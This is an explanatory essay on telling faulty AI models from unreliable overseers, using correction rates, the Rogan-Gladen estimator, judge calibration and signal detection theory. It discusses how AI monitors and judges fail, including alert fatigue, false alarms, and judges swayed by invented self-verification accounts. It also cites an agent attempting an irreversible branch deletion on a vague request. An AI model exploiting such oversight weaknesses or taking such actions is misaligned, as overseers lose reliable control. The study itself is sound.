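# Do frequent corrections mean a faulty model or an unreliable overseer?

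## What a correction rate counts

The correction rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that an overseer rejects. An overseer is any person, classifier, AI monitor or institution that judges another party's outputs and can correct them. A correction is any act of rejection: flagging an output as faulty, blocking it, editing it, overriding it or reversing it. Correction rates are easy to collect, since every block is logged. A high rate can result from a faulty system or from an overseer that is too strict, inaccurate, tired or required to follow a bad rule, though people usually read it as evidence that the system is faulty.

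Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a large number of interventions doesn't by itself show that oversight is effective. They also warn that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. Their definition covers only people, though software now does much of this monitoring.

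### Four everyday cases

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents, programs that plan and carry out changes to software by themselves. The developers checked finished work, but they also set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it and watched it run. A developer who narrows an agent's permissions in advance may prevent faults, which then never appear in a log of corrections. The correction rate also depends heavily on what the reviewer is looking at. Users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

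A guardrail classifier is a small AI model that screens what users ask of a larger model, or what the larger model answers. If the classifier detects biology in a question to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passes the question to a less capable model. This can happen when someone asks for help interpreting a lab result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a "fallback", and at launch the company deliberately made almost all biology questions trigger one.

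An AI monitor checks an agent's actions, often before they take effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic designed its monitor to block such a command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

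In content moderation, the watched party is usually a person. Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) describes an Instagram user in Brazil who posted images honouring the love stories of older lesbian women. Two contained a word that Meta, Instagram's owner, lists as a slur, though the user had reclaimed it in a positive sense. Meta removed the post as hateful conduct. After the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, raised the case, Meta concluded that it had made an error and restored the post.

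### Who corrects whom

The Instagram case contains two corrections. Meta corrected the user by removing the post, and the post's restoration corrected Meta. Corrections involving AI also run in both directions. A reviewer who rejects a model's output corrects the model. A doctor who dismisses a warning from prescribing software corrects the overseer, because the software was checking the doctor.

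An override is a person's decision to go against a system's recommendation or alert. A reversal is a second body's decision that the overseer's first decision was wrong. A reversal always counts against an overseer, but an override can count against either party, depending on who was overseeing whom. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on a head scan and a radiologist overrides it. The radiologist was overseeing the tool's diagnostic work, so the override counts toward the tool's correction rate. If the hospital had instead installed the tool to double-check reports that radiologists had already written, the same override would be an objection to the tool as overseer. In both arrangements the override records only a disagreement, and the radiologist may be the one who is wrong.

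Corrections of overseers are not rare. In the EU, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal procedures over two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). (People choose which decisions to appeal, so this is not the error rate of moderation as a whole.)

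### The four possible outcomes

To know whether a correction was right, one has to know whether the output was really faulty, and a log of corrections does not contain that. Imagine for a moment that someone does know. An AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are faulty and 90 are sound, and an overseer goes through them all:

| | Really faulty | Really sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer flags it | 8 right flags | 18 false alarms | 26 |
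| Overseer lets it through | 2 misses | 72 right passes | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A false alarm, or false positive, is a correction of a sound output. A miss, or false negative, is a faulty output that the overseer lets through. The flag rate is the share of all outputs that the overseer marks as faulty, which is 26% in this example. The fault rate, or base rate, is the share that are actually faulty, which is 10%. Mistaking the flag rate for the fault rate would make the system seem more than twice as faulty as it is.

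Three further measures describe the overseer:

- Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves alone: 72 of 90, also 80%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 8 of 26, or about 31%.

An overseer can correctly judge four in five sound outputs and four in five faulty ones and still be wrong most of the times it flags an output, because sound outputs far outnumber faulty ones.

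Authors use these terms differently, which causes confusion. Anthropic defines the false-positive rate as the fraction of harmless actions that its monitor blocks, which in the table would be 18 of 90, or 20%. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for the fraction of alarms that are false, which for the same overseer on the same day would be 18 of 26, or 69%. "Sensitivity" also has a second meaning. In signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how observers pick out a signal from noise, it often means the general ability to tell two kinds of thing apart.

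The unit of counting also matters, because a low rate of false alarms per action can produce a much higher rate of denials per session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of coding sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one denial by its monitor, and offers this as evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. In a separate test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If a session has 25 checked actions, all harmless, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one denial is 1 − 0.996²⁵, or about 9.5%. Gusto's sessions may have been very different, and its denials may well have been right, but a monitor that stopped nothing dangerous could also have produced the 10% figure.

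With real cases rather than an invented table, someone has to decide what was actually faulty. This reference judgement is the more trusted decision used to check the overseer's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people re-examine flagged cases to estimate false alarms and review a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. Another method uses seeded cases, which have a known right answer and are placed unannounced among the overseer's ordinary work.

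Even a trusted judge needs a standard for deciding whether a block was correct. If the user in Anthropic's example did want the remote branches deleted, Anthropic would still call the block correct, because its rule is that a vague request does not authorise an irreversible act. Someone who cared only about what the user wanted would call it a false alarm.

### How an overseer can be unreliable

An overseer's threshold is how suspicious an output must look before the overseer flags it. Its discrimination is how well it tells faulty outputs from sound ones, regardless of the threshold. An overseer can fail because its threshold is badly set, its discrimination is poor, its rule is wrong, or its attention lapses.

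An overseer that can tell correct work from faulty work will still flag too much or too little if its threshold is badly placed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error. They then added increasingly elaborate accounts of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work, without changing the recommendations or the evidence. In the most susceptible model, wrong rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Across the five models, detection of the planted errors stayed above 99% throughout.

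Not every strict threshold is a mistake, though. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests it knew were likely harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and says it expected the refusals to frustrate users. Whether such a threshold is badly placed depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which can't be judged from the false alarms alone.

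Poor discrimination is harder to repair. Yan and colleagues examined 510 alarms that safety monitors had raised about AI agents, in four combinations of monitor and dataset. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs. True and false alarms had received similar suspicion scores, so raising the threshold enough to remove most of the false alarms would also have removed many true ones.

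An overseer can also apply a wrong rule exactly, as software tests do when they are written incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives AI models real programming problems and accepts or rejects their code by running tests the models cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found material flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests tried to import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a simpler case from another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which the task asked for one space but the hidden test expected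 two.

Something similar happened at Meta, which keeps banks of forbidden images so software can remove matching copies automatically. Someone wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, and the software removed copies across the platform. The Oversight Board found that 215 users had appealed and 98% of the appeals had succeeded, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. This is a false-positive cascade, in which one false alarm causes further errors.

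Finally, attention declines with workload. For a coding study, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour was under study. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Working in an artificial environment with no project of their own at risk may have made them careless from the start, but that would not obviously explain the further fall. A reviewer worn out in this way makes fewer corrections, so the agent's record improves while the oversight gets worse. When the tired person is the one receiving warnings, as with a doctor using prescribing software, overrides may increase instead. Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in people's appropriate responses to alerts after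 they have received many.

### What hangs on the diagnosis

A developer can retrain a faulty model or restrict what it may do. When the overseer is at fault, those measures waste effort and may do damage, since training a model to satisfy a bad test teaches it the test's mistakes. The overseer then needs to be retuned, retrained or replaced, depending on its fault. Chen and colleagues point out that an overseer with poor discrimination calls for a more capable model, whereas a misplaced threshold calls for recalibration. A single accuracy score does not show which is needed.

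Anthropic repaired one overseer, its biology classifier, by rewriting the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, producing new training data from them and retraining the classifier. Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If someone had counted the earlier fallbacks as failures of Fable 5 and retrained that model instead, the classifier would have kept intercepting the same questions.

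After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It then audited the new benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The faults could make models look either worse or better than they were, because some tests were too strict and rejected working code, while others checked too little and let incomplete fixes through.

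Blaming the overseer can be just as serious an error. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the human reviewers blocked 143 of the same commands. On a chart of correction rates, the monitor would have looked more than six times as strict as the reviewers, and a manager might have wanted to loosen it even though every command was dangerous.

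## Why the same flag rate fits a bad model and a bad overseer

An overseer flags some of the faulty outputs it sees and, by mistake, some of the sound ones. The faulty outputs contribute the fault rate multiplied by the overseer's sensitivity. The sound outputs contribute their own share multiplied by the chance of a false alarm, which is 1 minus the specificity. Together they make up the flag rate:

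flag rate = fault rate × sensitivity + (1 − fault rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the earlier example of 100 outputs, 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 gives 0.26, which matches the 26 flags in the table.

A log of corrections gives only the left-hand side of the equation. Epidemiologists have the same problem estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the share of positive tests provides one piece of information for an equation with three unknowns.

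Suppose an overseer goes through 10,000 outputs and flags 1,000. Each of these combinations would produce that result:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Fault rate | Right flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 10.1% | 910 | 90 | 91% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.2% | 111 | 889 | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 47% | 947 | 53 | 95% |

If the specificity is 99%, the flag rate almost equals the fault rate, and the model is wrong about one time in ten. If it is 91%, the model's fault rate is only about one-eighth of that, and most of the flags are false alarms. The two overseers would be hard to tell apart in daily use, since both pass more than nine in ten sound outputs. The bottom row shows the opposite error, where an overseer that seldom raises a false alarm but catches only one fault in five makes a model that fails almost half the time look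 fairly good.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) show in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that certain pairs of sensitivity and specificity could not have produced a given rate. At a flag rate of 10%, an overseer that does better than chance must have a specificity of at least 90% and a sensitivity of at least 10%. The fault rate could still be anything from zero to 100%.

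### Why rare faults make most flags wrong

An overseer's precision depends on how often the model it watches produces faulty outputs. For the overseer with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 91% of flags are right when 10% of outputs are faulty, 48% when 1% are, and 8% when 0.1% are. The corresponding flag rates are 9.9%, 1.9% and 1.1%. A developer who cut faults a hundredfold would see the flag rate fall only about ninefold, because the number of false alarms on sound outputs hardly changes.

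Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts and estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of views are of violating content, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless views will be wrong in about half of its positive labels. Missed violations distort the estimate much less because there are few violations to miss, so Pinterest tunes its labeller mainly to avoid false positives. When experts check the false positives that remain, they usually find borderline material rather than harmless posts.

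Lewis and Torgerson give an example based on a British legal case. One of 118 cattle tested positive for tuberculosis in a district where the disease is rare, so the remaining 117 were due a blood test with 90.9% sensitivity and 96.5% specificity. They estimated that about 1% of the herd was infected. At that rate, a cow that failed the blood test had only a 20% chance of having tuberculosis.

### Solving for the fault rate

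Anyone who knows the overseer's sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the equation:

fault rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The numerator is the flag rate minus the rate at which a faultless model would be flagged. The denominator, called Youden's J, is the probability that the overseer flags a faulty output minus the probability that they flag a sound one. The flag rate rises by J as a model goes from faultless to entirely faulty, so dividing the numerator by J gives an estimate of the fault rate.

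A small J makes the conversion treacherous. With J at 0.89, as in the top row of the table, the chance variation in a sample of 10,000 outputs puts a margin of about ±0.7 percentage points on the fault rate. With J at 0.04 the same sample gives ±15 points, even if the overseer's error rates are known perfectly. At zero the overseer flags faulty and sound outputs equally often, and the flag rate carries no information about the model. (A J below zero is less of a problem than it sounds, because an overseer that is reliably wrong still carries information.)

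An overseer that never flags anything has a J of zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. No calculation based on that flag rate of zero could have revealed the defects. The language model behind the gate had often detected the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations it recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the company had set the gate to fail only on crashes and a few fixed checks. For a gate that flags 10% of conversations but catches only about a fifth of the faults, Zhang and colleagues put the true fault rate between 29% and 56%. That range is only illustrative, since they had to assume the specificity and measured sensitivity on recurring patterns of failure, not on single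 conversations.

The estimator can also return impossible answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with an estimated specificity of 96.8% to count similar pairs of review comments on scientific papers. Whenever the raw rate fell below 3.2%, the formula gave a negative number, which the study replaced with zero. A negative result can be due to chance in a small sample, but it can also mean that the error rates were wrong for the material.

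Those error rates usually come from cases that people have checked by hand, and checking only a few leaves a lot of uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. After correction, the estimated prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity estimate, which was based on 32 uninfected people in an earlier study, one of whom had tested positive.

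### Correcting the scores of AI judges

Developers now routinely have one language model grade the answers of another, and often report the grades as they stand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to these grades. People label a calibration set, which the judge also grades, and comparing the two gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Both go into the formula along with the judge's rejection rate on the full test. (Lee and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers rather than faults, which leaves the algebra the same.)

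Their confidence interval allows for chance in the test set and in both halves of the calibration set. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimated fault rate P is

[F(1 − F)/n + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

where F is the flag rate over n test outputs, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound calibration examples. Grading more test outputs is cheap and shrinks only the first term. The human labels set the limit on the rest.

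In the example with 1,000 flags, suppose the overseer's error rates were measured on 100 faulty and 100 sound examples. The interval for the fault rate runs from roughly 8% to 12% if the specificity was 99%, and from zero to about 8% if it was 91%. Two hundred labels are therefore just enough to tell these two situations apart.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, while corrected ones did about 95% of the time. They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It removed most of the bias for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined there was accurate enough to beat averaging the human labels.

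Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prefer prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the average gap between the judge's labels and human labels from the judge's overall score. This method does not divide by J, and they prove that its variance is smaller in large samples. Lee and colleagues object that it gives wrong estimates if the share of faults differs between the calibration and test sets, whereas Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the fault rate and the judge's error rates together, using human labels to limit the error rates to a plausible range. This makes the estimate less variable when labels are scarce, but introduces some bias if the range is wrong.

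A judge's error rates can differ greatly between models, so a developer who measures them once and reuses them for every new model can get badly wrong results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and the judge, Mistral Large, assessed their reasoning without seeing the final answers. It rejected about 30% of Gemma's answers and 17% of Qwen's, even though Gemma got more right by the answer key (77% against 72%). The judge had wrongly rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's.

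Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Qwen made the comparison worse. Gemma actually led by 4.8 points, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind and the corrected scores put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Applying the same formula with separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which was no longer misleading but was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the gap between them, before trusting a shared correction. That check would have clearly exposed the problem in biology. On mathematics questions, the gap in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma behind with high confidence when the models were almost tied.

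### Did the model change, or the overseer?

The question often comes up when the flag rate changes. Suppose the overseer has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the model has a fault rate of 1.2%, and the flag rate has been steady at 2.1%. One week it jumps to 10%. The model's fault rate may have risen to 10.1% under the same overseer, or the overseer's specificity may have fallen to 91% with no change in the model.

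Both hypotheses predict a flag rate of 10%, so the jump makes both more likely but doesn't change the odds between them. If the developer released a new model that week, one might put the chance of such a deterioration at 5% and the chance of an unannounced change in the overseer at 1%. The odds that the model is the cause are then five to one, a probability of 83%. If instead someone rewrote the overseer's instructions and left the model alone, the two chances might be reversed, and the probability would be 17%. These figures leave out other explanations, such as a change in what users ask for.

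Checking a few randomly chosen flags by hand can quickly show whether the model or the overseer is more likely to be at fault. If the model deteriorated, 91% of the flags are correct, compared with 11% if the overseer became less reliable. Each false alarm therefore divides the odds that the model is at fault by about ten, and each correct flag multiplies them by about eight. After a model release, two false alarms in a row would lower the probability that the model is at fault from 83% to 5%. After a rewrite of the overseer's instructions, two correct flags would raise it from 17% to 93%. Checking outputs that the overseer passed is much less useful. About 1.1% of them would be faulty if the model had deteriorated and 0.14% if it had not, so a reviewer might have to read hundreds to notice the difference.

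At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues similarly treat a sudden rise in the measured rate of a rare violation as suspect, because labelling errors tend to push that rate upwards. They relabel the same posts and have experts check the positive labels that most influence the estimate before they accept that the rise is real.

Another way to separate the hypotheses is to have the current overseer score old material. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, considers an AI product whose answers are scored by a language model that its provider can update without notice. Li keeps 200 items with fixed human labels and has the current judge score one of them for every five new answers. Changes to the product can't alter those items, so if the judge's scores on them drift away from the human labels, the judge has changed. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110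 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. The method needs enough checking to work. With 50 items, and one re-scored for every 20 answers, it attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse. Li's rule still attributes the change to the judge in such cases, because a changed judge can't be trusted to show a decline in the product, so this result doesn't rule out a decline.

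Comparing two versions of a model is easier if the overseer has stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge's errors cancel in such a comparison, provided they are the same for both versions. In the equation, the false alarms drop out and the change in the flag rate equals J times the change in the fault rate. But Mistral Large judged both models in the biology test, and its errors were very different for the two. A new version that words its correct answers differently could draw more false alarms from an unchanged overseer. Li's fixed items would not reveal this, since none of them came from the new version. Someone would have to check the new version's own flagged answers.

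## Telling a strict overseer from an inaccurate one

An overseer that raises many false alarms may have a low threshold for flagging errors, or it may be poor at telling errors from correct outputs. Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish the two.

### From suspicion to a decision

The theory assumes that the overseer has some degree of suspicion about every output. For a software monitor, this may be a score between 0 and 1, and for a human reviewer, a feeling that something is off. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but some sound outputs look suspicious and some faulty ones don't. The overseer flags an output when its suspicion exceeds a threshold, and a strict overseer has a low threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

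In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another of the same width for faulty ones. Discrimination is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, which statisticians write as d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The overseer in the earlier example of 100 outputs caught 80% of the faulty ones and flagged 20% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68. Suppose it now reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, at three different thresholds:

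| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 48 | 10% | 54% |
| Middle | 180 | 20 | 26% | 31% |
| Low | 450 | 5 | 55% | 17% |

The flag rate rises more than fivefold, though the model is the same and the overseer is no worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is higher for a better overseer. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output looks more suspicious to the overseer than a randomly chosen sound one. That chance is 88% for this overseer and 50% for one that guesses.

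Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, had five experienced radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least two months apart. Twenty showed cancer. At first the radiologists could recall as many women as they liked for further tests, then at most 30, then at most 20. Their median sensitivity fell from 80% to 65% to 55%, while specificity rose from 81% to 92% to 95%. Those medians give a d′ of 1.72, 1.79 and 1.77, so the limits seem to have moved the radiologists along a single ROC curve. The researchers conclude that performance fell, partly because the area under the curve dropped from 0.84 to 0.75. But the radiologists gave confidence scores only to lesions in the cases they recalled, and with fewer scored cases the calculated area can shrink even if the reader is just as perceptive.

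Instructions to an AI model have a similar effect. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests is overseeing its users. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 language models safe and unsafe requests and varied only the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing unsafe requests than when it stressed answering. At the models' average d′ of about 2.4, this shift corresponds to refusing 81% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. More specific instructions also made the models refuse more readily, but didn't reliably make them better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, which depended mostly on the model.

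The exact sizes are uncertain because another language model classified the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of the 105 responses checked. Still, a developer who responds to complaints about a monitor by rewriting its instructions will probably change its flag rate more than its accuracy.

### The threshold that costs least

Let p be the probability that an output is faulty, given everything the overseer has seen. Flagging the output is a mistake only if it is sound, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is faulty, so the expected cost of passing is p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the second amount exceeds the first, which rearranges to:

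p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a fault and flagging a sound output are equally bad, the overseer should flag any output that is more likely faulty than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the overseer should flag any output with more than a 1% chance of being faulty. An output just above that threshold should be flagged even though such outputs are sound almost 99 times out of 100.

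If a false alarm and a miss each count as one unit of loss, the high threshold in the table has the lowest total loss, at 93 units, against 200 for the middle threshold and 455 for the low one. If a miss counts as 99 units, the order reverses, with 945 units for the low threshold, 2,160 for the middle one and 4,797 for the high one. The best possible threshold is then even lower. It flags about 75% of all outputs, and 87% of its flags are false alarms. Low precision alone therefore doesn't prove that anyone set the threshold badly. Developers make some safety classifiers strict on purpose because they consider misses much worse than false alarms.

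When some errors are worse than others, it is better to adjust the decision threshold than the training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a standard source on this problem, argues that changing the balance of positive and negative training examples has little effect on the classifiers that standard methods produce.

By the same formula, flagging at a 1% chance of a fault treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and whoever runs the overseer should be able to defend that number. The overseer's probabilities also have to be accurate. If it puts the chance of a fault at 1% when it is really 0.01%, it will flag far more than its own threshold justifies.

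### Flagging more and missing more

Suppose two overseers each review 1,000 comparable outputs, with the same number of faults in each batch. Overseer A flags 100 outputs and misses 20 faults. Overseer B flags 150 and misses 30. B caught ten fewer faults with 50 more flags, so it raised 60 more false alarms. This is true whether each batch contained 40 faults or 100, so the comparison doesn't require knowing the fault rate. Strictness can't explain B's record, because lowering A's threshold for flagging would have reduced its misses, so B must be worse than A at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

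The same arithmetic can reveal inaccuracy in an overseer that flags less. If B had flagged 90 outputs and missed 35 faults, it would have caught 15 fewer faults with 10 fewer flags, and so raised 5 more false alarms.

If B had flagged 150 and missed only ten, it might just be stricter than A. It might also be somewhat better or worse at discriminating, and these two counts would not show which. The usual solution is to compare overseers at the same false-alarm rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) does this for monitors that look for signs of harm inside a language model. Any monitor catches more by flagging more, so the study sets each threshold to flag exactly as many harmless items as the model itself refused. At those thresholds, the monitors did no better than the model's own refusals.

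Many AI judges return only a verdict, with no visible threshold to adjust. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for a score on a fixed scale and apply their own cut-offs to it. This produces a curve for any judge that will give scores, though the curve is coarse if the judge uses only a few of them. They prove that when two judges are compared at their default thresholds, the one that seems more sensitive can be worse along the whole curve.

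In another test, seven judges that had been set to be similarly steady assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Consistency from one reading to the next is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell which differences matter.

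### Radiologists and pneumonia

The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu applied the test to radiologists in a 2022 study, using data on 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarises the study. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on who was available when the patient arrived, so radiologists working at the same place and time saw similar patients. A pneumonia diagnosis counts as a flag, and sending a patient home with undiagnosed pneumonia counts as a miss. A miss comes to light if the patient returns and receives the diagnosis within a few days.

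Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases on average, whereas they should have missed fewer if all the radiologists had been equally skilled. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the miss rate was 0.7 percentage points higher for those at the 90th percentile of miss rates than for those at the 10th.

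To estimate how much of the variation came from skill, Chan and colleagues had to add assumptions about how radiologists form and weigh their suspicions. In their model, removing all differences in skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Removing differences in preference, meaning how much worse each radiologist considers a miss than an unnecessary diagnosis, would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on misses. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the finding that radiologists who diagnosed more often also missed more cases does not.

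A less skilled radiologist may have good reason to diagnose more. The average radiologist in the study treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which implies diagnosing whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds about 13%. A skilled radiologist can confidently put most healthy patients below that threshold, while a less skilled one remains unsure about more patients and diagnoses many of them to be safe.

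The bell curves reproduce this effect. Suppose two overseers, one with a d′ of 2.5 and the other with a d′ of 1.0, each review 1,000 outputs containing 100 faults. Both give a miss 6.71 times the weight of a false alarm, the radiologists' average, and use the threshold that minimizes their own weighted errors. The better overseer flags 164 outputs and misses 13 faults, while the weaker one flags 250 and misses 42. Limiting the weaker overseer to 164 flags would prevent 73 false alarms but add 13 misses, which outweigh the false alarms prevented.

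Chan and colleagues found something similar when they simulated policies. Setting a single threshold for every radiologist made outcomes worse overall, and tailoring thresholds to each radiologist's skill helped only modestly. Raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile of skill helped much more. A manager who orders the heaviest flaggers to match everyone else may therefore make flag rates more uniform but cause more faults to be missed.

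But poor skill doesn't always lead to more flags. If an overseer couldn't tell faulty outputs from sound ones at all, every output in the example would have the same 10% chance of being faulty. That is below 13%, so its best policy would be to flag nothing.

Evidence from other medical imaging is mixed. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* studied six examiners of salivary-gland scans. The two with the poorest discrimination (0.97 and 0.83) were the only two who leaned towards calling a growth malignant, though six examiners are too few to establish a pattern. In *Radiologist characteristics associated with interpretive performance of diagnostic mammography*, radiologists who had trained more recently recalled patients on weaker suspicion, which raised both their sensitivity and their false-positive rate. Those who spent at least a fifth of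 their time on breast imaging caught 80% of cancers, compared with 70% for the rest, with no statistically significant increase in false positives, which looks like better discrimination.

Experience doesn't reliably predict whether overseers will differ in skill or in threshold. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who read more chest X-rays were generally more skilled. But *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004) found no evidence that greater reading volume or experience improved performance, and suggests that they may mainly affect the threshold.

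### When the comparison misleads

The test requires overseers to have comparable cases. The overseer in the 100-output example flagged 26 and missed two faults. With 20 faulty outputs instead of 10, the same overseer would flag 32 and miss four. Someone who mistook these results for the work of two overseers would conclude that the second was less skilled. Chan and colleagues checked for this problem and found that patient characteristics strongly linked to illness did little to predict which radiologist a patient got.

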